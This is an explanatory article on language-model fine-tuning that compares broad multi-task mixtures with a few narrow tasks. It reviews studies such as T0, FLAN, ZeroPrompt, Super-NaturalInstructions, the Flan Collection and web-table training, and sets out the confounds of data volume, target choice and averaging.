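# Why mixing many diverse tasks in language-model training can underperform a few well-chosen narrow tasks

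## What is being compared: many tasks against a few

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Developers train it in stages. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) to improve its predictions on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. During fine-tuning, which comes afterwards, the same network trains further on a much smaller set of examples that show the behaviour the developers want. Developers have to decide whether that smaller set should cover many kinds of work or only a few.

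A common recommendation is to train on as many kinds of tasks as possible, because several well-known experiments found that larger collections make a model better even at tasks it never trained on. Other experiments found that a small set of tasks, sometimes only one kind, does better than a large collection. Whether these findings conflict depends on what each experiment compared.

Apertus 1.5, a pair of open models from Swiss public institutions, went through a typical sequence of continued pretraining, then fine-tuning on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then reinforcement learning, then training on preferences between answers (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at each question, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. For example, *SUPERNOVA* (Suvarna,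 Phan and colleagues, 2026) gave an attempt 1 if its final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

### Tasks, sources and targets

A task is a set of input and output pairs that ask for the same kind of answer. Sentiment classification is a task: the input is a review, the output is "positive" or "negative". Translation into French is another, and Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, use an example of it that splits into three parts:

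- instruction: "Please translate this sentence to French"
- input: "The dog runs."
- output: "Le chien court."

The full task has many such pairs, each with a different sentence but the same request. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model the instruction and the input, and adjusts its weights to make the listed output more probable. The wording of the request may also vary. Wei and colleagues wrote ten versions for each of their 62 datasets, including a few that reversed the task, such as asking for a movie review with a given sentiment.

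Multi-task fine-tuning trains one model on several tasks together, and most papers call it instruction tuning when each task comes with a written instruction. The tasks in the training set are the source tasks. A mixture is the set of source tasks and each task's share of the training examples. *ADAPT* (Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh, 2025) names two standard ways to set the shares, either equally across tasks or in proportion to how much data each task has. A uniform mixture gives equal shares to all available source tasks. *A helps B while B hurts A* (Siboni and Rostami, 2026) uses this term for the default it tests against.

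Both schemes need adjustments in practice. Proportional shares let a few huge datasets crowd out the rest, so Wei and colleagues used at most 30,000 examples from each dataset. A small task can also run out of examples before it fills its share. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) describes a case where one task's share of a 50,000-example total was 289, but the task had only 240. The paper's procedure makes up the shortfall with examples from tasks that have extra.

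The task on which an experimenter measures performance is the target task. If it was not among the source tasks, it is a held-out task. Two ways of testing recur, both defined by Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. In a zero-shot test the model gets only an instruction. In a few-shot test the prompt also contains some worked examples, typically 10 to 100 in their experiments, and the weights stay as they are. (Some papers also say "few-shot" when they fine-tune on a few dozen examples, which does change the weights.)

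How new a held-out task is to a model depends on the rule for holding it out. If a model has trained on one dataset of film reviews, another dataset of film reviews will be fairly similar to its training data. Wei and colleagues therefore grouped their datasets into families of tasks with a similar format or skill, and removed the whole family being tested from training. To test entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), they trained a model on no entailment data. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS*, set aside 154 tasks from 12 categories and also dropped any training task built from the same underlying dataset as a test task, which left 757 English tasks for training.

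Transfer is how much training on a source task changes a model's score on a target task. It can be positive or negative, and it depends on the baseline, such as the untuned model or a model trained on another mixture.

### The puzzle

Wei and colleagues found that the average score on three held-out task families rose as they added families of source tasks. *Few-shot Adaptation Works with UnpredicTable Data* (Chan, Pieler and colleagues, 2022) reports a result that fits poorly with this. Fine-tuning on tables from one software-help website raised the average over 52 test tasks by 7.5%, compared with 6.7% for 40 curated datasets. This is surprising because none of the test tasks concerned software, and a broad collection should be at its strongest on an average over many tasks.

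Ye, Lin and Ren (2021), in *CROSSFIT*, asked whether it is better for a model to be "well-rounded" or "specialized and targeted" before it is given a new task. Their phrasing leaves three things open, and different answers to them can change which of two mixtures ranks higher.

### What decides the outcome of a comparison

Comparisons between many tasks and a few depend partly on whether the experimenter knew the target task when choosing the source tasks. Someone who wants a model for one job can test candidate sources on that job and keep only those that help, but someone building a general assistant has no single target to test them on. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) even chose which saved copy of the model to use by its score on the training tasks, so that no example from a held-out task could influence the choice.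 Choosing a narrow set for a known target uses information that was not used to build such a broad collection, and the narrow set may win more because of that information than because it is narrow.

Knowing the target doesn't always lead to a small mixture, either. Suvarna and colleagues had 23 targets. In one scheme, they ranked source tasks by average benefit and took the top two. In another, they took the top two for each target and pooled them, which can add up to far more than two tasks. The pooled scheme did slightly better, with the model solving 22.8% of the questions at least once in eight attempts, against 21.7%. When they took only the top one, ranking by average did better. Their final dataset contains 31 tasks.

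Comparisons also differ in what they hold fixed as the number of tasks changes. Under a fixed budget, *B* training examples are split equally among *n* tasks, so each task gets *B*/*n* and every added task leaves fewer examples for the others. Siboni and Rostami used a budget of 6,000 examples, so a single source task supplied all 6,000, while each of seven supplied about 857. The alternative is to fix the number of examples per task at *m*, so the total, *nm*, grows with every added task. Chan and colleagues did this in one series of runs, with at most ten examples per task. If the larger mixture does better in this kind of comparison, the cause may be the extra tasks or just the extra data.

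Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, point out that an experimenter can keep the number of training steps the same or the number of examples from each task, but not both. They fixed the steps, so networks trained on more tasks saw fewer examples of each. In one experiment, they trained small networks from scratch on 8 or 16 tasks with whole numbers, then gave each network twenty examples of a new task, finding the number just before a given one. The 8-task network reached 72% accuracy and the 16-task network 21%. Doubling the 16-task network's training, to make up for the fewer examples of each task, raised its accuracy to 36%. Dilution therefore explains some of the gap in this case, but apparently not most of it, though the networks are tiny and the 72% varied by about ten points between repeated runs.

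Studies can also fix other quantities. Kadasi and colleagues fix the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, because one summarization example may be as long as dozens of classification examples. Suvarna and colleagues fix the amount of compute. Comparisons between finished models usually fix nothing. Wang and colleagues report that the model they trained on their large collection beat InstructGPT, an OpenAI model 16 times its size, by 9.9 points on a measure of overlap with reference answers. The two models differ in architecture, data and training method, so we can't attribute the gap to the number of tasks.

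The size of the budget also matters. In *Empirical Analysis of Task Mixture Effects in Small-scale Instruction Tuning*, Jung and Jung (2026) tested 51 mixtures drawn from five tasks. Mixtures of one or two tasks did best with small datasets, and certain mixtures of three did best with larger datasets.

The score may be for a single target or an average over many. The invented numbers here show accuracy in percent for a model before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on each of two mixtures. The broad mixture has sixty source tasks, and the narrow one has two, both with questions that take several steps to answer.

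| Target task | Untuned model | Broad mixture | Narrow mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classification | 40 | 52 | 41 |
| Sentiment classification | 50 | 62 | 48 |
| Multi-step questions | 30 | 36 | 46 |
| Average | 40 | 50 | 45 |

The broad mixture scores five points higher than the narrow one on average but ten points lower on multi-step questions. A paper about general ability and a paper about multi-step questions could therefore report opposite winners from the same runs, and both would be right. The choice of baseline also matters, because the broad mixture still scores six points above the untuned model on multi-step questions. The narrow mixture shows negative transfer on sentiment classification, where it scores two points below the untuned model.

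Even the average depends on which tests someone chose. If there were two more tests of multi-step questions, and each model scored the same on them as on the first, the averages would become 44.4 for the broad mixture and 45.4 for the narrow one. The narrow mixture would move ahead without any change to the models.

The same trade-off appears in real training runs. Siboni and Rostami selected mixtures for one target at a time. Across eight such cases, the selected mixture scored on average 2.4 points below the uniform mixture on the other tasks. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) reports a related trade-off in reinforcement learning, where a setting that put more weight on the weakest task raised that task's accuracy but lowered the average.

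Averages can also hide losses. Ye and colleagues use relative gains because their tasks have different measures. In their two-task example, one task rises from 50% to 70%, a relative gain of 40%, while the other falls from 40% to 30%, a relative loss of 25%. The average is a relative gain of 7.5%, which could be mistaken for a mild improvement on both tasks.

### Three meanings of "diverse"

Researchers on both sides call their broad mixtures diverse, which can mean that a mixture has many tasks, many task families or varied content. A collection can have one of these without another. Wang and colleagues' collection has all three, with 1,616 tasks of 76 types, covering 33 domains and 55 languages. If training on it helps, that result alone doesn't show which kind of variety was responsible.

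Papers quote the number of tasks more often than any other figure, but it is the least comparable between them. Sanh and colleagues count 12 tasks where others would count 62, because they treat all datasets that test one general ability as a single task. Ye and colleagues count 160, but they drew five separate samples from each and give an "effective size" of 800. Chan and colleagues count 413,299. They turn a web table into tasks by hiding one column and having the model fill in each missing cell from the rest of its row, so a table with three columns can yield three tasks. Nearly all of their tasks have this same form.

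Families are also hard to count, in their case because someone has to decide which tasks belong together. Sanh and colleagues acknowledge that the categories are fuzzy, citing commonsense reasoning, a label that other papers apply to anything from grade-school science to graduate-level theorems. Ye and colleagues kept the number of source tasks at 45 and changed only the families, so that all, about half or none of the tasks were classification. The average relative gains from multi-task training on ten held-out classification tasks were 11.7%, 11.8% and 11.9%, respectively. Sharing a family with the target made no visible difference, and they concluded that their categories might not match how skills transfer between tasks.

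The tasks in a training set and its content can vary independently. Siboni and Rostami generated eight types of task, including definitions, multiple choice and critiques of method, from the same 110 papers on motor control, so their mixtures differ mainly in what the model has to do and much less in what it reads about. Researchers who can't build their data this way often estimate variety by measuring how dissimilar the texts are, which can mislead. *AgentMercury* (2026) describes a large set of artificial business tasks whose descriptions all follow one template. Judged by wording, 8.3% of the tasks had a near-duplicate. But the tasks differed in the operations they required, and comparing the wording mostly failed to detect those differences.

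## Number of tasks: the evidence that more of them helps

Most of the experiments behind the common advice to train on many tasks date from 2021 to 2023. Within about a year, training collections grew from a few dozen datasets to more than 1,800 tasks.

### T0: more datasets and more wordings

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, by Sanh and colleagues, describes three models trained from the same 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a pretrained Google model. T0 trained on 39 datasets, T0+ on 49 and T0++ on 55. The researchers tested each model with several wordings of every request and took the median accuracy. On five datasets that none of the three had trained on, the median rose with both additions of datasets. Even T0 beat the untuned T5 on all 11 of its held-out datasets, and it matched or beat GPT-3, a model about 16 times its size, on nine.

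However, the five datasets all test entailment, so they show the effect of going from 39 to 55 training datasets on only one task family. The added datasets also weren't a random sample. The first ten were datasets that OpenAI had used to test GPT-3, and the other six came from SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. Adding a dataset always changes which tasks a model trains on as well as how many, and this design can't separate the two effects. In a broader check, the models with more training datasets also scored higher on most of 14 unusual tasks, such as solving logic puzzles, from a benchmark called BIG-bench.

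Sanh and colleagues also varied the number of wordings while keeping the datasets fixed. Going from one wording per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median on eight of the 11 held-out datasets. Adding prompts that reversed the task then raised the median on nine of the 11. A reversed prompt asks for a different kind of answer, so it is in effect a new task that uses the same data.

### FLAN: more task families

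Wei and colleagues ran their experiments on FLAN, a fine-tuned version of a 137-billion-parameter Google model. To test the effect of adding task families, they held out entailment, commonsense reasoning and closed-book question answering (factual questions with no text to consult). They then added the other seven families to the training mix one at a time, starting with the family that had the most tasks. The average held-out score rose with every addition except sentiment analysis, and was still rising at seven. Every run lasted 30,000 training steps, so the models with more families did not train for longer. But because the families were always added in the same order, we can't tell from the results how much each one contributed.

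In a second test they kept all seven families and changed how many datasets represented each. Using up to four datasets per family instead of one improved the held-out average by almost 10%. Adding more wordings per dataset made hardly any difference, and none with four datasets per family. The finding on wordings differs from the T0 result. Sanh and colleagues suggest this is because their own prompts varied more in length and style. In one of them, the user poses as a website administrator asking whether to merge two questions.

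The way FLAN presented its tasks mattered a great deal. When Wei and colleagues trained on bare inputs and outputs, without instructions, the average over four held-out families was 37.3, against 55.2 for the normal version. Putting the name of the dataset in front of each input brought it to about 47. All these models trained on the same tasks, so the gap of almost 18 points has nothing to do with their number. (Part of it may come from a mismatch, because the model that trained without instructions still received them in the test.)

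### Small models that got worse

In the FLAN experiments, Wei and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on many tasks can hurt small models. They repeated the fine-tuning, with about 40 tasks, on models of five sizes. It substantially improved performance on held-out tasks at 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, but worsened it at 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. They tentatively suggest that learning the tasks uses up a small model's whole capacity, while a large model has room left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

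Eight billion parameters is not a general threshold, because Sanh and colleagues saw gains on held-out tasks in a model with only 3 billion. They point to two differences from FLAN that might explain this. Their prompts were more varied, and their model had learned in pretraining to fill in missing text, whereas FLAN's had only learned to continue a text. Neither group tested these differences separately. Wang and colleagues later used T5 too, and their 3-billion-parameter model scored 54.3 on held-out tasks after fine-tuning, compared with 30.2 for an untuned T5 nearly four times as large. The harm therefore seems to depend at least as much on the kind of model or prompt as on size.

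### ZeroPrompt: a control for the amount of data

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) then raised the number of tasks to about a thousand in *ZeroPrompt*, taking most of them from their company's own work on Chinese sales conversations. In one task, the model reads a remark and decides whether the customer is asking what a medicine does, and in another, whether the salesperson mentioned a discount. They trained models on between 20 and 800 of these production tasks and tested them on others of the same sort. With few training tasks, the large models did far better than the small ones, but with 800, a model of 0.4 billion parameters did nearly as well as one of 12 billion.

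Because the amount of data grew with the number of tasks, Xu and colleagues also compared 800 tasks with 80 tasks that had ten times as many examples each. The table shows how models trained on each set scored on unseen tasks.

| Model size (parameters) | 100 tasks, 128 examples each | 80 tasks, 1,280 examples each | 800 tasks, 128 examples each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 70.5 | 82.5 | 87.3 |
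| 1.5 billion | 84.0 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| 12 billion | 84.8 | 88.7 | 89.4 |

The last two columns have the same total, since 80 × 1,280 and 800 × 128 both equal 102,400. (The counts are per answer option, so a yes/no task has twice as many examples.) Spreading this data over ten times as many tasks adds 4.8 points for the smallest model, 3.0 for the middle one and 0.7 for the largest.

The first two columns show how much extra data can help without extra tasks. The second mixture has 20 fewer tasks than the first but eight times as many examples, and the smallest model gains 12.0 points from the change. Going from 100 tasks to 800 at 128 examples each raises its score by 16.8 points, so extra data alone could account for about 12 of those points. For the largest model, extra data could account for 3.9 of the 4.6 points gained. Comparing only the first and last columns would therefore greatly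 overstate the benefit of adding tasks.

The advantage shrinks as models grow, perhaps because larger models need fewer tasks to learn what the tasks have in common. Scores may also have been close to the highest achievable on this test. On the ten production tasks for which Xu and colleagues list results, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained directly on each test task averages 90.7, barely above the scores in the last column. If about 91 is the practical limit, no collection of tasks could have helped the largest model much.

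The production tasks also resemble one another, and the result was weaker on tasks from other sources. Xu and colleagues tested their 1.5-billion-parameter model on public Chinese datasets as they added production tasks to its training. Intent classification, which identifies what a speaker wants, improved, but some other tasks, such as sentiment analysis, did not follow the same pattern. The average over all the public datasets did not rise steadily. They conclude that their finding holds only where training and test tasks have something in common.

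A separate test added public task families to the training set one after another and measured the score on news classification, which was initially held out. Adding intent classification raised the score from 17 to 49. Tasks that compare two sentences then lowered it by seven points, and most other families barely changed it. Adding news classification itself raised the score from 50 to 81. The sentence-comparison tasks had the opposite effect on entailment, raising its score from 32 to 37.

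### Super-NaturalInstructions: tasks against examples

Wang and colleagues tested their models on 119 held-out English tasks, a much wider range than in the earlier studies. They drew their smaller training sets at random from their 757 English training tasks, so the curve does not reflect one particular order of adding tasks. The score of the 3-billion-parameter T5 rose log-linearly with the number of training tasks, which means that every doubling added roughly the same amount. One more task therefore adds about four times as much to a collection of 100 as to a collection of 400.

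They then varied the number of examples per task. The score stopped improving at 64 examples per task, although the tasks had up to 6,500 each. This makes it unlikely that the first curve rose only because more tasks meant more data.

In ZeroPrompt, by contrast, going from 128 to 1,280 examples per task helped a lot. But those models were trained on only 80 to 100 tasks, while Wang and colleagues used several hundred. More examples per task may still help when tasks are scarce, though this is only a guess, because the two studies also used different models, languages and kinds of task.

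How much model size matters is still disputed. Xu and colleagues wrote that it matters less when there are very many tasks, but Wang and colleagues reply that larger models kept improving substantially in their experiments. Wang and colleagues' test left more room for improvement, since their 11-billion-parameter model scored 62.0 on the held-out tasks, while one trained directly on those tasks reached 74.3. Both groups agree that extra tasks can make up for a smaller model. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the 3-billion-parameter T5 model scored 48.4 with 128 tasks, and the next size down scored 48.0 with all 757.

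### Flan-PaLM's 1,836 tasks

Later in 2022, Chung and colleagues merged several of these collections with some new data, making a collection of 1,836 tasks, and used it to train Flan-PaLM, a version of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. To find out how the number of tasks affects performance, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, trained T5 models of five sizes on random subsets of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks, and on the full collection. Every subset included the same eight tasks, so they could test every model on the same trained tasks as well as on new ones.

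The best number of training tasks depended on the target. Performance on the eight familiar tasks peaked at around 200 training tasks and then declined, although larger models peaked later and declined less. On MMLU, a held-out exam covering 57 subjects, scores rose log-linearly with the number of tasks, and every model size except the smallest scored highest with the full collection.

Longpre and colleagues warn against concluding from the MMLU curve that still more tasks will help, because the curve treats all tasks as equal. They started from an equal mixture of six sources and left out one source at a time. Super-NaturalInstructions supplied most of the tasks, 1,556 by their count, but leaving it out lowered the MMLU score only from 47.3 to 46.8 and raised the average on the familiar tasks by a point. Leaving out a much smaller source, the part of the T0 project's collection that did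 not overlap with FLAN's, lowered MMLU to 44.7.

Training on one collection at a time gave similar results. A 3-billion-parameter T5 trained on the original FLAN collection, which has 62 tasks, scored 41.4 on MMLU without worked examples. The same model scored 35.6 when trained instead on Super-NaturalInstructions, which has about 25 times as many tasks. The best score, 50.3, came from training on the full merged collection with all of its training methods.

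One of those methods was reversing tasks, as in T0. Without the reversed tasks, the MMLU score fell from 50.3 to 41.7, while the average on familiar tasks stayed at 73.8. New kinds of request improved performance on unfamiliar tasks even though they came from datasets already used in training.

Broad training also proved useful as preparation for narrow training, so a developer with one target task can use both in turn. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 and Flan-T5 (T5 after training on the full collection) on single target tasks. Flan-T5 learned faster and reached higher accuracy, in line with earlier results for ExT5, a model trained on 107 tasks.

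### Variety with the amount of data held fixed

All these collections consist of existing datasets, which differ in quality, difficulty and length. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation*, avoided this problem with an artificial task. The network receives a rule and a string of letters, and must apply the rule to the first place where it fits. For the rule "an → ot" and the string "banana", the right answer is "botana". They trained small networks from scratch, each on a million examples, and varied how many different rules those examples covered. They tested the networks on rules that were not in the training set.

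The ability to apply new rules appeared fairly abruptly, at around 400 training rules. Networks that trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even with thousands of examples per rule, while networks that trained on 1,000 or more always did. A variant of the experiment gives an idea of what happens below the threshold. It included strings to which the rule did not apply, which the networks were supposed to leave unchanged. Networks that trained on too few rules returned every string unchanged, including those to which the rule did apply.

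One explanation is that memorizing is enough when there are few rules, but a network has to learn the general operation when there are many. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports a similar change in other artificial problems, including linear regression. As the number of training tasks grew, the networks' predictions shifted from matching those of a memorizing method to matching those of a generalizing one.

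These experiments isolate the number of rules very well, but a new rule is a much smaller step than a new task family, because every rule and every test item calls for the same operation. To make the test less like the training set, Zhang and colleagues restricted the training rules to strings with a strong pattern, such as letters repeated several times, and tested on strings with weaker patterns. Networks trained on one type of pattern never succeeded, however many rules they had, and combining two types did not help. Networks trained on three types reached high accuracy with 5,000 rules, but 500 were too few.

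They then tested a practical case, writing computer code. They trained two pretrained code models on 20,000 examples, which were either all programming exercises or a mixture in which general requests from a dataset called Alpaca replaced some of the exercises one for one. Each score is the average percentage of problems solved across four versions of standard coding tests.

| General examples out of 20,000 | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | CodeQwen 7B |
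|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.2 | 65.4 |
| 1,000 | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| 2,000 | 67.2 | 68.1 |
| 3,000 | 66.2 | 67.9 |
| 4,000 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| 5,000 | 64.5 | 66.9 |

Both models did best with 2,000 general examples, or 10% of the total, and gained about three points. With more than that, the advantage shrank. (The results for 4,000 are identical for the two models on every test, which looks like a copying error, so that row deserves little weight.)

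With a larger budget of 75,000 examples, the best mixture contained only 2,500 from outside programming. It scored 68.4, compared with 66.4 for programming alone. A mixture with 15,000 outside examples, split between general requests and reasoning problems, scored 65.9, slightly below programming alone.

Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence for diversity, and a small amount of diversity did help. But the best mixtures were still at least 90% programming, so someone arguing for narrow training sets could cite the same results.

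### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments use newer models and harder tasks, but few separate the number of tasks from the amount of data. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) trained Qwen3 models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on computer security puzzles, using between 10% and 100% of the available puzzles. Scores on three sets of test puzzles mostly rose as the share of training puzzles increased. On one set, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 60.4% before training, 58.2% after training on a tenth of the puzzles and 73.6% after training on all of them. The gains were smaller on a professional-level test. Each training puzzle came with three recorded solution attempts, so ten times as many puzzles also meant ten times as much data, which ZeroPrompt's control suggests could matter a lot.

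In a better-controlled comparison, *Forge* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on difficult optimization problems, with either three or ten kinds of problem and about the same total amount of data. The average score on tests of other skills was 53.0 with three kinds and 53.6 with ten. The paper calls this striking and recommends variety over volume, but a gap of 0.6 points is weak evidence for that advice. The result does show that the average score didn't fall when each kind of problem had less than a third as much data.

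*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) looked at variety in the instructions, which had helped T0 but not FLAN. It used Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. In every training example, four randomly chosen words replaced the usual names of the moves (up, down, left and right). Models trained this way did much better when the test used unfamiliar names, probably because a model trained on fixed names can ignore the part of the prompt that defines them. Such a simple change may have worked because training varied the same thing the test changed, the names of the moves.

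### Which targets gained

How much a broad collection of tasks helps depends heavily on how closely the test resembles it, including in the style of the prompts. T0 had trained on dozens of datasets and done well on its own tests. When Wang and colleagues ran it on their own held-out tasks, it scored 32.3, barely above the 30.2 of the same model without multi-task training. Their own model of that size scored 62.0. They suspect T0 did poorly because it had trained on a very different style of instruction from the one in their test.

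Some tasks gain little or nothing from instructions. Wei and colleagues found that FLAN beat its untuned version on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun-resolution tasks that ask the model to finish a sentence or paragraph. Pretraining had already taught the model to continue a text, so an instruction to do so added little. Likewise, when Sanh and colleagues removed the instructions from the prompts for one such test, HellaSwag, T0's median accuracy rose from 33.65% to 57.93% without further training.

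There is good evidence that adding tasks raises the average score on targets that resemble the training tasks, though each added task helps less as the collection grows. But the smaller collections in these experiments were mostly random samples, or whatever datasets the researchers happened to add first. A random sample of eight tasks is a weak baseline for a collection of 1,836, because it will usually contain little that is relevant to any particular target. None of these curves compares the full collection with the eight tasks that best suit the target.

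## A narrow training set: the web-table experiments

Chan and colleagues began by trying to extend the task-count curves to hundreds of thousands of tasks, which tables on the web can supply with almost no human labour. If more than a thousand tasks do better than a few dozen, that many might do better still. But adding tasks did not help, and the training set that scored highest came from the help pages of a single website.

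### From web tables to tasks

The website was support.google.com, and one of its tables includes these two rows:

| If you want to | Then |
|---|---|
| Get a page or site removed from Google | Submit a URL removal request. |
| Report spam | Submit a spam report. |

Each row becomes one example. The input is the visible cell plus the column headings in square brackets, "[If you want to] Report spam [Then]", and the output is the hidden cell, "Submit a spam report." If the left column is hidden instead, the model must infer the goal from the action.

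Chan and colleagues started from about 50.8 million tables, collected from the web in 2015. They kept only English tables with at least six different rows, and rejected those made up largely of numbers, names or symbols. The remaining 2.1 million tables yielded 5.6 million candidate tasks. They then limited each website to 2,500 tasks, which removed most of the candidates. Without this limit, one site with college reviews would have supplied 41% of the tasks. They also dropped tasks in which nearly all the answers were the same, or in which the same input had two different answers. This left 413,299 tasks from 23,744 websites, most with fewer than 50 examples.

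Many of these tasks would make poor exercises for a person. In one, the input is a band's name and the output is one of its songs, with nothing to indicate which song.

### Training with examples in the prompt

The training method comes from Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *MetaICL*. Each training item consists of *k* solved examples of one task, followed by one more input, and training raises the probability of the correct output for that last input:

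log *P*(*y*ₖ₊₁ | *x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*ₖ, *y*ₖ, *x*ₖ₊₁)

Here each *x* is an input and each *y* its output. The tasks keep changing, so the model should get better at working out a new task from the examples it is given. The tests have the same layout, with 16 solved examples in the prompt.

Chan and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 774 million parameters, and tested it on 52 tasks that Min and colleagues had used. These include sorting news stories by topic, judging the sentiment of reviews, detecting hate speech and answering science questions. Every task provides a list of possible answers, and the one the model gives the highest probability counts as its answer, so the model doesn't have to write any text.

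### Broad and narrow sets

Chan and colleagues first varied the number of table tasks, with at most ten examples from each. Scores did not improve beyond 40 tasks, and they fell beyond 5,000 tasks. About 400 examples therefore gave the model nearly all of its gain from mixed tables. Taking at most one task from each website, which makes the content more varied, made little difference. At 40 tasks with ten examples each, training on curated datasets (built by researchers for language tasks) scored about a point higher than training on tables.

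They then trained on 70 narrow sets, one at a time. Twenty each came from a single website, thirty were clusters of tables with similar content, and twenty were single curated datasets. Some did better than the broad mixtures and others much worse. The table compares the best narrow set with two broad ones, showing changes in percentage points relative to the untuned model.

| | 5,000 mixed table tasks | 40 curated datasets | support.google.com |
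|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | about 50,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Mean change | +5.6 | +6.7 | +7.5 |
| Median change | +2.8 | +3.5 | +3.6 |
| Largest gain | +43.0 | +44.7 | +47.1 |
| Largest loss | −17.3 | −12.5 | −10.0 |
| Tests that improved (of 52) | 33 | 32 | 37 |
| Tests above chance (23 before training) | 23 | 31 | 34 |

Training on the mixed tables raised the mean by 5.6 points without increasing the number of tests on which the model beat random guessing. Training on the Google help pages raised that number from 23 to 34.

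The content of the narrow sets does not readily explain why some did well. Four of the five best were about software, including a cluster of tables about website cookies, but two clusters of highly repetitive software tables were among the worst. Video-game trivia did as well as the 5,000 mixed tasks. Two websites with study questions and answers look much more useful than trivia, but they did poorly, as did tables from Wikipedia. Two curated datasets made the model worse on average than it was before training. The task in one of them is to identify the topic of a Yahoo Answers question, even though one of the tests was the similar task of sorting news stories by topic.

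Human judgements of quality did not predict which tasks would help either. Chan and colleagues had annotators sort 2,000 table tasks into high, medium and low quality. A high-quality task had to test a useful ability and contain enough context for a person to choose the right answer. One sign of low quality was that nobody would notice if the answers were shuffled. When the researchers trained on 200 tasks of each grade, the results for the high-quality and low-quality sets were less than one point apart, and the high-quality set did no better than tasks drawn at random.

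### The 0.8-point margin

Training on the help pages gave a mean score 0.8 points higher than training on the 40 curated datasets, and a median 0.1 points higher. Over 52 tests, a 0.8-point difference in the mean is about 42 points in total, so a 42-point advantage on one test would be enough to produce it, and scores on single tests did move by that much during training. Chan and colleagues repeated each run with three random seeds, which reduces the noise from sampling tasks but doesn't make the 52 tests more representative.

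Chan and colleagues also identified the help pages as the best of 70 narrow sets by their score on the same 52 tests. The highest of many noisy scores usually overstates how good the winner is. The 40 curated datasets had no comparable advantage, since they were chosen at random from a pool of 90.

A smaller problem is the way Chan and colleagues chose how long to train each model. They saved a copy after each of five passes through the data and kept the one that did best on 50 development tasks. These tasks came from the curated pool of 90, so a model trained on curated data had probably already trained on some of them. That makes its scores on them a less reliable guide to its performance on new tasks, and may have put it at a slight disadvantage.

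But the help pages supplied only a fifth as many examples. So the experiment is good evidence that a small set on an unrelated subject can do about as well as a broad curated collection, but only weak evidence that it does better.

Curated data did better than table data in two further experiments with other models, tests and training methods. In the first, Chan and colleagues used CrossFit, the test collection by Ye and colleagues, and trained the model BART on a few examples of each target task before testing it. Training first on 5,000 table tasks raised the average over 20 targets from 46.7 to 47.8, while training first on 120 curated tasks raised it to 49.1. Three targets account for all of the gain from tables, and scores on the other 17 fell by almost a point on average. In the second experiment, on the FLEX benchmark, table tasks raised the average from 69.3 to 70.7 and curated tasks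 raised it to 77.9. Chan and colleagues point out that FLEX's training tasks were chosen to overlap with its test tasks, which would favour the curated set. They did not try the help pages alone in either experiment.

### Why unrelated tables might help

Chan and colleagues conclude that the narrow sets improved the model's ability to use examples in a prompt, whatever the subject.

The paper's best evidence that models weren't learning about a subject is that very different training sets improved the same tests. Of the ten tests that improved most after training on documentation for an open-source phone, eight were also in the top ten after training on general facts. If the models had been learning about a subject, the two sets should have helped with different tests. A fifth of the tests also accounted for 60–80% of the total improvement.

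The ten tests that improved most across all the training sets have fixed answer options, such as "positive" and "negative", but so do the rest of the 52 tests, including those that hardly improved. The fixed options are therefore not evidence that the model learned to choose from a list.

The untuned model's scores on those ten tests are more informative. Subtracting the typical gain from the typical final score gives a starting score no higher than random guessing on seven of them. On news topics, which had four options, the model started at about 13, compared with 25 for guessing. Min and colleagues scored such tests with a measure that gives about 10 to a model that always chooses the same one of four equally common answers. If Chan and colleagues used the same measure, as their matching baseline scores suggest, the untuned model probably gave nearly every story the same label. After training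 on the tables about cookies, it scored 63. The model may already have been able to tell sports from business before this training, and only needed to stop favouring one label.

### Gains from scoring answers differently

Min and colleagues' results allow a rough check on this, because they tested a way to remove such a bias without training, called channel scoring. It compares how probable the input is given each answer, rather than how probable each answer is given the input as in ordinary scoring. A label that the model tends to produce regardless of the input then has no built-in advantage.

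The next table combines results from both studies. The 52 tests fall into five overlapping groups. "Curated tasks" are tasks from outside the group being tested.

| GPT-2 large | Small datasets | Classification | Question answering | Entailment | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, ordinary scoring | 38.2 | 37.4 | 40.2 | 34.0 | 33.7 |
| Untuned, channel scoring | 43.1 | 46.3 | 40.8 | 39.9 | 45.4 |
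| 5,000 table tasks, ordinary scoring | 43.7 | 46.1 | 42.3 | 36.3 | 45.7 |
| Curated tasks, ordinary scoring | 43.2 | 38.2 | 38.7 | 49.0 | 33.1 |
| Curated tasks, channel scoring | 49.1 | 50.6 | 41.9 | 54.6 | 52.2 |

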